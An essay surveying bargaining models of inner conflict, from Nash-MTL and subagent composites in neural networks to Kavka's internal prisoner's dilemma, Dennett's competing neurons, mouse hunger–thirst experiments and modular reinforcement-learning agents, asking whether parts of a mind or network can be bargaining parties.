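*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method called Nash-MTL, which treats each update to a neural network's weights as a new bargaining game between the tasks the network is learning. Its disagreement point is leaving the weights unchanged.

Write g₁ and g₂ for two tasks' gradients, and suppose that training subtracts a small step Δ from the weights. Task 1's loss then falls by about g₁·Δ, the dot product of its gradient and the step, and Navon and colleagues treat this fall as the task's payoff. If the weights don't change, neither loss falls, so both fallbacks are zero. The Nash formula therefore maximizes the product of the two falls, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms,

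log(g₁·Δ) + log(g₂·Δ).

The method limits the length of the step. Lengthening a step that helps both tasks helps them more, so the best step uses the full length allowed. It must also point in the best direction, so that turning it slightly would not increase the sum. This requires the sum's own gradient,

g₁/(g₁·Δ) + g₂/(g₂·Δ),

to point the same way as Δ. The best step is therefore a weighted combination α₁g₁ + α₂g₂, in which a task has a larger weight the smaller its payoff. If we ignore the length of the step and set α₁ = 1/(g₁·Δ), substituting the combination for Δ gives

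α₁(g₁·g₁) + α₂(g₁·g₂) = 1/α₁

for task 1, and a matching equation for task 2.

Now suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 10). They are at right angles, so the term with g₁·g₂ disappears. Then α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0.1, and the step points along (1, 1). Each task gets 71% of the largest fall in loss it could get from a step of that length. Ordinary training adds the gradients and steps along (1, 10), which gives task 1 only 10% of its largest possible fall and task 2 more than 99%.

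The formula also deals with conflicting gradients. In the earlier two-weight example, tripling the length of task 2's gradient made an ordinary step raise task 1's loss. Nash-MTL would reduce α₂ to a third of its previous value and step in the same direction as before the tripling.

The equal treatment of short and long gradients depends on the assumption that training would stop without an agreement, but no task can stop training. If the designers gave up on the Nash formula, they would probably go back to adding the gradients, so the step along (1, 10) is a more realistic disagreement point. With that disagreement point, there would be nothing to bargain over, because any step of the same length that helps task 1 more must help task 2 less. Task 1 would be left with its 10%.

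When it was new, Nash-MTL had the best average result of ten methods compared on QM9, a benchmark in which a network predicts several properties of molecules. Its errors were on average 62% higher than those of networks trained separately for each property, compared with 178% for adding the losses and 126% for gradient surgery. Errors for a simpler method that also ignores the scale of the losses averaged 78% higher, so ignoring scale may account for most of the improvement over adding the losses. Navon and colleagues also reported the best results of the time on vision and reinforcement learning benchmarks.

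If a QM9 task could leave for a network of its own, that network would be a real outside option, and on average the tasks would do better by leaving. They share a network because the designers want to save computation.

*Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to networks that contain several experts. It moves the weights of a shared base expert towards those of the others. An expert's payoff measures how far the base expert moves in its direction, and its fallback is zero because without an agreement the base expert stays where it is. If two experts pull at right angles, one whose weights are ten times as far from the base as the other's gets no more influence over the direction of the move. Nguyen and colleagues report better results than earlier merging methods on language and image tasks, and also applied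 theirs to models with 14 and 16 billion weights. They point out that players can strengthen their positions by improving their disagreement points, but an expert in their method cannot do this because its fallback is always zero.

### A default predictor

In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) chose a fallback that could be put to use. In their setting, several groups of people must share one predictor, for instance of income. If the groups cannot agree on one, they all get a crude baseline, such as a prediction of the average income for everyone.

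Han and colleagues use the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution instead of the Nash formula. A group's possible improvement is the baseline's error minus the error of the best predictor for that group alone. With two groups, the rule gives each the same fraction of its possible improvement and makes that fraction as large as possible.

In one example, a model predicts the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages. Non-white workers had about ten times as much to gain over the baseline as white workers. A rival rule, minimax regret, minimizes the larger of the two groups' shortfalls from their own best predictors, without considering the baseline. It gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement and white workers −74%, which means white workers' predictions were worse than the baseline. If the possible improvements are 10 and 1, the shortfalls are nearly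 equal, at about 1.8 and 1.7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave each group 57% of its possible improvement.

The baseline protects both groups without either having to threaten anything, because the rule measures gains relative to it. This makes the baseline a sensible standard of fairness for whoever builds the predictor, but it does not establish what a group could insist on.

### Letting the parts compete first

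In *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026) divide a network's weights into blocks and assign one loss to each block. Training first changes each block only to reduce its own loss, which moves the blocks toward an equilibrium. The losses at that point become the fallback, or disagreement point. Training then adjusts all the weights together to increase the product of the improvements over those losses.

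A network with two weights, x and y, can illustrate this. Block 1 sets x and has a loss of (x−1)² + y², while block 2 sets y and has a loss of (y−1)² + x². In the contest, each block moves its own weight to 1, even though this raises the other's loss, and both losses are 1. Bargaining from there moves both weights to 0.5 and halves both losses. The contest is the fallback here, as the uncooperative marriage is in the separate spheres model.

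Foglia and colleagues tested the method on a small network that approximates the solution of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. They divided the space into three regions, each with its own loss and expert. After 500 steps with a starting step size of 0.01, the three losses totaled 1.15 on average over ten runs, compared with 1.22 for gradient surgery, the next best method. With a starting step size of 0.0001, the totals were 1.33 for the new method and 2.09 for the next best.

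That larger gap overstates the method's advantage, because the competitive phase always used a step size of 0.1. The method had therefore already made fast progress before it switched to the smaller step size that the other methods used from the start. At a step size of 0.01, where this head start matters less, the gap was smaller than the typical variation between runs.

In a second experiment, one part of the model generated images of handwritten digits and another was trained to tell them from real ones. Adding the bargaining phase produced better images than continuing the contest. This supports bargaining after a contest, but neither experiment compared the contest with another disagreement point, such as unchanged weights. Foglia and colleagues varied how close the contest had to get to equilibrium before bargaining began. With one run per setting, the total loss was about the same.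 The disagreement point may therefore have had little effect on the total loss, though it could have affected how the regions shared it.

The contest may also not have reached an equilibrium. The method ends it when every block's gradient for its own loss is small, which takes about 36 steps on average. A small gradient is necessary for an equilibrium but does not guarantee one.

Even so, this is the most promising fallback among the network models. It is what the blocks would get if each minimized its own loss, and at a true equilibrium no block would gain by doing anything else. Its weakness is that no block can go back to minimizing its own loss once the second phase begins. The training procedure then changes every block to suit the joint objective, even if one block's loss rises above its fallback.

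### Letting one part rule alone

In the contest, every part has to coexist with the others. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) compares a subagent's position in a group with what it would get if it alone decided everything.

Lee and colleagues represent a subagent by a probability distribution over outcomes, which describes both what it predicts and what it favours. A subagent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose the logarithm because language models are usually trained to maximize the log-probability of their training text. To form the composite agent, they raise each subagent's probability for an outcome to the power of that subagent's weight, multiply the results together, and rescale these products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. A subagent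 benefits if its average welfare under the composite is at least as high as under its own distribution.

Suppose there are two possible outcomes. One subagent gives the first outcome a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.2, and they have equal weights. Before rescaling, the composite gives √(0.9·0.2) = 0.424 to the first outcome and √(0.1·0.8) = 0.283 to the second. After rescaling, these become 0.6 and 0.4. The first subagent's average welfare under its own rule is

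0.9·log 0.9 + 0.1·log 0.1 = −0.325,

and under the composite it is

0.6·log 0.9 + 0.4·log 0.1 = −0.984.

The second subagent's average falls from −0.500 to −1.055, so both lose by joining.

Lee and colleagues prove that with two outcomes, two different subagents can never both avoid a loss, whatever their weights. The composite's probability for the first outcome always lies between the subagents' own. It is therefore too low for the subagent with the higher probability, unless that subagent's probability is 0.5 or less, and too high for the other subagent, unless the other's probability is 0.5 or more. The two exceptions cannot both hold, because the higher probability would then be no greater than the lower one.

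With three outcomes, both subagents can gain. Suppose one assigns them probabilities of 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01, and the other assigns 0.8, 0.01 and 0.19. Both favour the first outcome, and each gives almost no chance to the other's second choice. The composite raises the probability of the first outcome from 0.8 to 0.90, and the average welfare of each subagent rises from −0.540 to −0.509. Lee and colleagues prove that groups in which every subagent gains exist for any number of subagents, but also that in some groups no choice of weights lets every subagent gain. Even when a subagent gains, a part of it may lose.

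They also consider averaging the distributions instead of multiplying them, which amounts to choosing a ruler at random. No group can then gain without at least one member losing, because the subagent with the most predictable distribution does no better on average when another subagent rules. Its average welfare is then no higher than the ruler's, which is no higher than what the most predictable subagent would have had by ruling itself.

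Complete control is an odd fallback, because two subagents cannot both have it. In the rabbit example, it would be worth 1 an hour to either hunger or fear, and no deal could give both that much. A more realistic fallback is to pick the subagent in control at random. The choice of fallback matters, for example, when one subagent gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

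| What determines the outcome | Average welfare of each subagent |
|---|---|
| Its own distribution | −0.943 |
| The composite | −1.100 |
| A coin toss between the two distributions | −1.151 |

Both subagents lose by joining the composite if the alternative is ruling alone, but both gain if the alternative is a coin toss. The subagents and the composite are the same in each comparison, so whether the subagents should cooperate depends only on the fallback.

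### Is there a fair fallback?

Some writers treat the fallback as a question of fairness. In *Respecting Your Local Preferences*, Garrabrant imagines an agent with two parts. Two-thirds of the agent wants to save the world, and one-third wants to play video games. The larger part proposes spending all their time saving the world, but the proposal does not last, and the two parts turn to Nash bargaining.

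In the simplest version, each part's payoff is its share of the agent's time. If s is the share for saving the world and g the share for games, the weighted formula maximizes s^(2/3)·g^(1/3), which gives saving the world two-thirds of the time and games one-third. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* (2025) points out that multiplying payoffs this way assumes walk-away payoffs of zero. If the part that likes games could count on a tenth of the time anyway, the formula would divide only the remaining 0.9 in the ratio of two to one, so saving the world would get 0.6 of the time and games 0.4. The split therefore depends on what each part would get by default, as well as on the weights.

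In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor worries about defaults that come from threats. The post examines a rule under which the parties choose threats and then divide the gains equally, as the potters did in Nash's 1953 game. The rule rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. If you acquire an option that costs you nothing and that I would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 from me for not using it.

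Diffractor suggests that the disagreement point should be an equilibrium, where each side's fallback is its best response to the other's rather than a threat. The potters would then share 55 to 45, whereas they share equally in Nash's game. Foglia and colleagues' contest is the kind of fallback Diffractor suggests.

But there may be several equilibria. Suppose two components can each push or give way. If both give way they get 3 each, if both push they get nothing, and if only one pushes it gets 4 and the other gets 1. It is an equilibrium for either one to push while the other gives way. If they can transfer payoffs and share the gains from cooperating equally, the one that pushes in the fallback equilibrium ends up with 4.5 and the other with 1.5. They could also use a coin toss to decide who pushes in the fallback, which leads to 3 each after sharing the gains. Neither would gain by ignoring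 the coin if the other obeyed it, so this is a correlated equilibrium. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, but has no principled way to choose among them and no settled way to extend the idea to more than two parties.

A comment on the post proposes that the disagreement point should be whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but notes that nobody observes this if the parties always agree. Biologists had the same problem with the gobies and solved it by disturbing the groups. Researchers can do something similar with a network by training copies of it without the bargaining rule and measuring each task's loss, though the losses would still depend on which training method replaced the rule.

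### Who picks the fallback?

In the models of neural networks, the designer picks the fallback, and a component cannot improve it by refusing to cooperate. The designer can also change how much influence a component has without changing its fallback. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (Shamsian, Navon and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks in which one main task matters and the others serve only to help it learn.

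AuxiNash keeps the zero fallback of Nash-MTL but multiplies the logarithm of each task's payoff by the task's bargaining power. If two tasks have powers of 0.8 and 0.2 and their gradients are at right angles, the first contributes twice as much to the step as the second, regardless of the gradients' lengths. The method adjusts these powers during training to reduce the main task's loss on data the network has not trained on. In a simple demonstration with one helpful and one harmful extra task, it learned to ignore the harmful one. A task's power in AuxiNash therefore depends on how useful it is to the main task, not on whether it can refuse a bad deal.

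A designer could get a similar effect by changing the fallbacks. Suppose two tasks have gradients of length 1 at right angles, and the step also has length 1. With fallbacks of zero, both losses fall by 0.71. If the designer assigns task 1 a fallback of 0.3, task 1's loss falls by 0.79 and task 2's by 0.62, even though the change does not improve what task 1 would actually get if the bargain failed.

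## Are the parts of a mind or network bargaining parties at all?

A designer can give a task a fallback of 0.3 without asking whether the task would ever refuse a deal, because the number is an input to a formula used in training. Nobody sets an animal's fallbacks this way. Since the rabbit example, we have assumed that a drive can make a deal or break one, and much depends on whether that is true.

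Something needs more than a goal to be a bargaining party. A thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room is too cold, so it pursues a goal of a kind. But nobody can bargain with it, because it responds to an open window exactly as it responds to a frost, and it cannot give less heat to people who keep opening windows.

### What a party needs

The participation constraint can guide a party's behaviour only if the party has a lasting interest, because the losses from a breach come later. Suppose the rabbit's hunger had a one-in-five chance each hour of disappearing for good. A discount factor δ of 0.7 would then fall to 0.56, below the 0.586 needed for hunger to keep to equal sharing.

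The party's payoff must also differ from the whole agent's. If hunger and fear both gained exactly what the rabbit gained, they would agree about how to use every hour and have nothing to bargain over.

Finally, the way others treat the party must leave a trace that affects its later behaviour. If a farmer forgot everything overnight, his neighbour would have no reason to share with him.

Several components in earlier models lack at least one of these features. Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode has no payoff, and Ainslie and Monterosso's dieter has a new self each evening. Humphrys gives the agents in his robot lasting rewards of their own, but writes that each one "believes itself to be the entire nervous system". The food agent can learn how much it loses when the robot does something else, but not that a rival was responsible.

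### Does one person choose as a group does?

Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, questioned the common belief that one person's choices are much easier to explain than a group's. On the usual view, a person who cares about several things weights each one, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Musialik and Musialik (2019), in *Multiple utility concepts*, describe Kavka's alternative, in which each value has a subagent that tries to promote it and the person's action is sometimes the outcome of a game between the subagents. The choice then depends on the rules of the game as well as on how each value ranks the options.

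One of Kavka's examples is an internal prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither was. Suppose a woman's thrift governs her shopping and her love of comfort governs what she orders online at night, and each can be moderate or extreme. By the standard of thrift, the best outcome is that only thrift is extreme, followed by both being moderate, both being extreme, and only comfort being extreme. Comfort's ranking swaps the first and last of these. Each value therefore does better by being extreme whatever the other does, so she lives on porridge and orders luxuries at night, which is worse by both standards than if both were moderate.

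A person who added up weighted values would never choose an option that ranks lower than another on both values, because the other option has the higher total whatever the weights. Musialik and Musialik see a further advantage in Kavka's account, which is that it can explain a choice between values that have no common measure, since each player compares outcomes only by its own value. The participation constraint shares this advantage because it compares what hunger gets from a deal with what hunger would get without one, and never with what fear gets.

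The midnight luxuries would still be poor evidence of bargaining. Humphrys's agents can also miss an option that would suit them all, such as grazing beside the burrow, because they only compete. Kavka's account gives reason to doubt that a person always maximizes a single total, but it doesn't show whether the parts can make deals. Moreh (1993) commented on the article, and Kavka defended its central example in *Internal Prisoner's Dilemma Vindicated* (1993).

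Deals would be harder to keep in a mind with many parts. *Weakness of Will and the Free-Rider Problem* (Elster, 1985) cites conditions that Michael Taylor worked out for cooperation in many-player prisoner's dilemmas, and concludes that they are unlikely to hold except by accident. False alarms are one difficulty. If each drive wrongly detects a breach in 1% of hours, a mind with two drives will have a false alarm in about 2% of hours, and a mind with ten in almost 10%.

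### The case against inner parties

*Does internal bargaining and geometric rationality explain ADHD & OCD?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats self-control as successful bargaining between a person's subagents. On this view, people with ADHD are easily distracted because their subagents fail to agree on priorities, but can become absorbed in one activity for hours when their subagents' interests temporarily align. The post still contains the writer's instruction to the AI model Claude to list the main features of ADHD and explain how the theory accounts for them. Because the theory can explain both distraction and absorption this easily, neither symptom is evidence for it.

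A commenter on the post objects that subagents lead to the homunculus problem. A homunculus is an imaginary little person inside the head who does the thinking. When we cannot explain someone's behaviour as the work of one coherent agent, we bring in several, each as coherent as the one we gave up on. The commenter's own plans rarely fail because of a broken agreement between subagents. The commenter gets excited imagining the good results, starts work, and then discovers the unpleasant details.

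The reply is that the commenter is taking subagents too literally, and could say "shard", "fragment" or "component" instead. The commenter answers that bargaining implies parties with preferences, possible actions, beliefs about how those actions serve their preferences, and some way to exchange information. Without these, the theory amounts only to the claim that parts interact and the result is sometimes a mess.

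This list is longer than it needs to be, since the farmers could keep their deal without speaking, and a party can follow a good rule without any beliefs about why it works. The commenter's main point is still right. Calling a drive a fragment makes the claim more modest, but it removes the reason to expect the drive to keep or break deals. Someone who uses the weaker word can't keep applying the participation constraint without further argument.

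Inner conflict can also be explained without deals. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, another LessWrong post, describes a model in which brain systems send competing bids to the basal ganglia, brain structures that help select actions. A strong bid suppresses the others until one action wins. When a predator bursts into a restaurant, the threat system's bid rises, and the diner stops eating and runs. Learning changes how much each bid counts. Someone who checks a phone when bored usually finds something interesting, so the habit's bids gain weight, even if the person regrets the habit. The model accounts for sudden switches, slow changes of habit and the feeling of struggle, and no bid in it depends on whether another system has kept an agreement.

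For a neural network, the sceptic can be more exact. Suppose a routing mechanism sends a share p of the inputs to expert 1 and the rest to expert 2, and that their average losses are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. The whole network's loss is

L = pℓ₁ + (1−p)ℓ₂.

Training lowers L partly by changing expert 1's weights in the direction that lowers ℓ₁, and the size of the change is proportional to p. It also moves inputs towards the expert with the lower loss. If ℓ₁ is 0.5 and ℓ₂ is 0.3, moving a hundredth of all inputs from expert 1 to expert 2 reduces L by 0.002.

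Training does not reward expert 1 for getting more inputs, because the only payoff is L, which both experts share. Expert 1 also does not retaliate when it is neglected. As p falls towards zero, the changes to its weights also fall towards zero, and if p reaches zero, its weights stop changing.

This argument applies to parts that share one loss. If designers instead train each part on a separate reward, each part has its own payoffs.

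### Neurons that compete for a living

One of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's two answers to the homunculus problem, proposed in 1978, replaces the little person in the mind with a committee. Each member has a simpler job than the whole, and each member's own parts have simpler jobs still, until the parts only add numbers or pick the larger of two, which a machine can do. Dividing a mind into agents this way is not circular as long as the agents become less clever at every step. This creates a problem for a theory of bargaining, because the simplest parts, which explain the most, are also the least able to keep track of a deal.

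Dennett (2008) explains in *Competition in the brain* why he no longer likes the comparison with committees and machines. A computer's circuits get all the power they need however well they perform, so they have nothing to gain or lose. Neurons, he now thinks, must compete for the energy and raw materials that keep them alive, and the winners are those that connect well and contribute to influential patterns of activity. He does not think neurons are conscious in any rich sense. He also considers them good team players, unlike cancer cells, because they compete for influence rather than trying to multiply.

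The LessWrong discussion *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc* quotes the evidence that led Dennett to ask what neurons get out of their work. When the neuroscientist Mike Merzenich sewed a monkey's fingers together, the brain areas that represented the two fingers shrank, then soon recovered after the stitches came out. In people who wear a blindfold for eight weeks, the visual cortex begins to adapt to reading Braille by touch. Dennett suggests neurons take on new work because a neuron without work stops receiving the chemical signals it depends on and eventually dies.

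Some commenters reply that the brain may just be balancing its load. One compares it to a red-black tree, a way of storing data in branches of roughly equal length. The branches seem to even themselves out, but the program only applies local rules that don't involve length. The same commenter sees no sign in Dennett's examples of a neuron benefiting itself while harming the brain. Another accepts that neurons vary and some die, but argues that too little selection happens among them within one lifetime to make selfish neurons common. Such selection might explain some brain cancers.

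On the other side, a commenter points out that bacteria choose the better of two nutrients, and that neurons are far more complicated than bacteria. This makes it believable that a neuron could have a goal, but so could a thermostat, and a bargaining party needs more than a goal.

If Dennett is right, a neuron has a lasting interest in survival, and its payoff differs from the brain's. Its fallback is death, so v is close to zero and it should accept almost any terms. But we lack evidence that a neuron does less for neighbours that have treated it badly. Even if a brain's neurons compete, hunger may not compete as a unit, because the neurons that produce it may be one another's rivals.

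### Retaliation without foresight

A better reply for defenders of inner bargaining is that a part can behave as if it were bargaining without understanding anything. Each of the rabbit's drives could have a switch. While the switch is off, the drive leaves half of every hour it controls to the other drive. If the other drive ever takes a whole hour, the switch turns on permanently, and the drive then takes everything it can. This is the same threat the farmers make, and it needs one bit of memory and no foresight.

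Natural selection or trial-and-error learning might produce a rule like this, as selection produces gobies that stop feeding before they grow too big. To produce one in a brain, either process would need a signal that another drive, rather than the weather, had caused a shortage. Bodily need cannot supply that signal. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* models need as something that builds up over time, and in its experiments, stimulating the neurons with light changed behaviour with the timing that the model predicted. In such a system, past hunger affects present behaviour only through how hungry the animal is now.

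The switch must also stay on until the drive next has control, and some process must favour the rule because the rule benefits the drive. Brains and networks face different problems here. Evolution would keep the switch, like a strike, only if it helped the whole animal. Learning could use a separate measure of success for each drive, but it would have to link a drive's sacrifice now to better treatment many hours later.

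People's habits sometimes develop in response to earlier harm without any planning. The post on akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, describes Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing was unsafe and so agrees to everything. As an adult he takes on too much, and he develops a second habit of avoiding people who might ask him for things. When that is not enough, he becomes exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. Each response makes up for damage the last one did. But the damage is to Eric's life as a whole, and none of his habits treats another better or worse because of what it did.

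The same post quotes a passage from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* that comes closer to describing an exchange. Minsky was growing sleepy over a problem, so he imagined that a rival was about to solve it, and his anger kept him awake. In his terms, Work used Anger to stop Sleep. He thinks evolution must have removed any direct way for one part to switch off another, because a part that could turn off sleep would soon wear out the body. He adds that people who promise themselves rewards for working often break the promise or demand a larger reward, which sounds very much like limited commitment. In the story of the rival, though, Anger gets nothing in return for its help, so Work has tricked Anger rather than made a deal with it.

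### A test by history

The "as if" reply turns the dispute into a question about behaviour. Under limited commitment, the drives' shares should change the way wages do in Thomas and Worrall's model. Suppose hunger and thirst each get half of a mouse's day. If the minimum share hunger must get rises to 45%, nothing should change. If it briefly rises to 60%, hunger should get 60% and keep it until thirst's minimum exceeds 40%.

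If the brain gave hunger and thirst fixed weights, hunger's share would rise a little in both cases and fall back afterwards. If the stronger need won outright, it would get everything while it was stronger. So the best evidence would come from animals that have the same needs now but different pasts.

| How the mind divides its time | What should matter in the past, if present needs are equal |
|---|---|
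| Fixed weights | Nothing |
| The stronger need wins | Nothing |
| The current behaviour tends to continue | The most recent choice |
| Learning from rewards | Which choices paid off |
| Limited commitment | Which component last had to get better terms, and whether any component broke the deal |

A pause can help distinguish inertia from a deal, because inertia should fade while the animal waits, whereas the terms of a deal should stay the same.

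### Hungry and thirsty mice

Richman, Ticea and colleagues came close to running this test in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023). They kept mice short of food and water, held their heads still and placed two spouts within equal reach. After one smell, a mouse could get a drop of water or a drop of salted liquid food, depending on which spout it licked first. After another smell, it could get neither. The 15 mice completed 22 sessions in all, each lasting hundreds of trials and ending when the mouse had had enough of both.

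The mice made long runs of the same choice and then suddenly switched, rather than satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, alternating regularly or choosing at random. When the two needs were roughly equal, a mouse repeated its last choice more than 90% of the time. A 6% chance of switching after each choice fitted the run lengths well, which implies runs of about 16 choices on average. Thirstier mice chose water more often, but a mouse's last choice predicted its next one significantly better than its relative need did.

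Past treatment made no detectable difference beyond that. The pattern of earlier rewards did not significantly affect when a mouse switched or how long its next run lasted. The amount of water a mouse drank in one run was also unrelated to the amount of food it had eaten in the run before, although a mouse making up for a long wait for water should have drunk more.

The mouse was also more likely to switch the longer the interval between two choices, as we would expect from inertia. Richman and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain's activity drifts randomly across a landscape with a dip for each need. A stronger need makes a deeper dip, so activity usually stays there longer, but random movement can carry it into the other dip at any time.

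In a further experiment, researchers used light to activate thirst neurons in two mice that were hungry but not thirsty. Some of the 69 bursts made a mouse switch from food to water, while others had no visible effect. What the mouse had eaten beforehand did not affect the result. The mice kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off, then drifted back to food. If hunger and thirst were bargaining under limited commitment, a better share for thirst should have lasted until hunger could obtain more, but these mice were so hungry that hunger might have been able to do so almost at once.

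Recordings from seven mice also make it hard to find two separate bargaining parties. About a fifth of the neurons in each session carried information about the next choice before the smell arrived, and these neurons were spread across many brain regions. Most neurons responded to several features of the task. The neurons that detect thirst are a distinct group, but whatever represents the current goal doesn't seem to be specific to any one need.

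The study's results fit noisy competition with inertia much better than they fit a bargain. They also show that a fair division needs no agreement, since two equal needs will each get half the drops in the long run if control switches between them at random. But there was little to gain from a deal between hunger and thirst in this experiment. Each drop was only about 5 microlitres, and a mouse that takes sixteen drops of food and then sixteen of water ends up about as well off as one that alternates. The farmers gained from sharing because their grain did not keep, whereas a mouse's body stores what it takes in. Hunger and thirst also didn't shut each other out for long, so there was no obvious breach to remember.

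A stricter experiment would test whether thirst responds to how hunger has treated it. In one group of mice, choosing food would close the water spout for ten minutes. Each mouse in a second group would be paired with one in the first, and its water would close whenever its partner's did, regardless of its own choices. After a week, the researchers would make all the mice equally hungry and thirsty and let them choose freely in a new cage. If thirst does respond to past treatment, only the first group should favour water. The new cage is needed because the first group will also have learned that choosing food closes the spout, and in the old cage that alone could lead them to favour water.

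### Learners with separate needs

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built artificial agents whose parts certainly have payoffs of their own. Each agent moved around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5, fell slightly with every step and had a target of 5. One type of agent used a single network, with a reward that combined all four levels. The other had four networks, each rewarded for bringing a different level closer to its target. Each of these networks gave every possible move a value, and the agent normally took the move with the highest total. The two types had the same number of adjustable weights, about 1.09 million.

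The single learner improved with more random movement at the start of training, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent needed almost no random movement to match or beat the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because each network is taken to new places when the others determine where the agent moves. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one level at 20. On average over 50 runs, the modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single learner lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

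The reward formula may explain some of that last difference. The single learner's reward is the drop in the square root of a sum, which adds up the fourth powers of the gaps between each level and its target. If all four levels are 1 away from their targets, closing one gap lowers the square root from 2 to 1.73, for a reward of 0.27. If one level is stuck 15 above its target, closing one of the other gaps earns only 0.002. A separate network would earn 1 in either case. With one level stuck, the single learner therefore had very little incentive to look after the others.

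A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents had advantages in a variety of environments. They explored without being told to, coped with change, and kept their levels steady as the number of needs grew. The paper suggests that this may be why people have long described themselves as having several selves.

These are good reasons to build an agent from parts with separate interests, and perhaps for evolution to have done so. But they support combining the parts by a fixed rule, without deals between them. In the 2022 design, the networks received information about the surroundings and all four internal levels, but no record of which network's advice the agent had followed. A network also couldn't get better terms by exaggerating its values, because training keeps correcting them towards the rewards it actually gets.

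Adding up the drives' values can identify a compromise that competition between the drives misses. In the earlier example with a fox in sight, grazing beside the burrow has a total value of 11 (3 for the rabbit's hunger and 8 for its fear), compared with 10 for hiding and 6 for feeding. It also has the highest total, 16, when there is no fox. This method requires no threats between drives and doesn't depend on their patience.

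The result depends on the scale of the rewards. If all of fear's rewards were ten times as large, hiding would win by 100 to 83 with a fox in sight and by 100 to 97 without one. The rabbit would never eat, and hunger would have no way to change that.

### Would recent networks pass?

The network models of 2025 and 2026 give no stronger evidence that the parts are bargaining parties. Each block in Foglia and colleagues' contest has its own loss but responds only to the other blocks' current weights. Lee and colleagues' subagents have lasting preferences and a measure of welfare, but nothing that happens to a subagent changes how it behaves. Pu and colleagues' simple Atari games overwhelmed the harder ones, but not in response to anything the harder games did.

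Some training procedures do have a memory, because they update the weights using a running average of past gradients. If each step keeps 90% of the old average, a gradient from ten steps ago still counts about a third as much as a new one. But the average records only which way the weights were moving, not which task harmed which.

Researchers could apply the test by history to a network. They would train two copies, neglecting one task for a long time in the first copy only, until each task had the same loss in both. They would then give both copies the same new examples. If the copies learned different things, that would show that the past mattered, though their weights might differ for reasons unrelated to the neglect. The difference would show retaliation only if it harmed the tasks that had gained from the neglect more than it harmed others, and if it disappeared when no other task had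 gained.

A future network could pass the test. If each part had its own reward, a memory and information about which other part had acted, training might well produce something like the rabbit's switch. *Selection processes for subagents* speculates that an AI system trained to imitate people, under strong pressure to pursue goals effectively, might develop several agent-like modules that in effect vote or trade. Unlike voting, trades that depend on future favours would require memory of past treatment.

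### Describing a mind and designing a compromise

People also use bargaining models to decide what would be fair, and for that purpose the parts do not have to be bargaining parties. Suppose a student has 20 free hours a week for music and sport. Last month she spent 4 hours a week on music and 6 on sport, and she decides to keep those hours and divide the other 10 equally. Music gets 9 hours and sport gets 11. She has used the old hours as a disagreement point, and it makes no difference whether her love of music could refuse to cooperate. We can object that the old hours are an unfair starting point, but not that they misdescribe a threat, because she isn't using them to describe one.

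The same is true of Han and colleagues' shared predictor and of the networks that Navon and colleagues trained with the Nash formula. The formula may be a good way to stop one task from dominating the others. Better results are a reason to use it, but they are not evidence that the tasks bargained, just as the student's timetable is not evidence that music and sport did.

Real threats matter again when nobody can enforce the design. Suppose a dieter decides that hunger and restraint should each control half of her day. If hunger would be in control 80% of the time if the deal failed, as in the earlier rabbit example, and hunger did respond to how restraint treated it, her equal split would be fair but would not last. A training procedure, by contrast, can impose an equal split on two tasks whatever their fallbacks, because neither task can break it.
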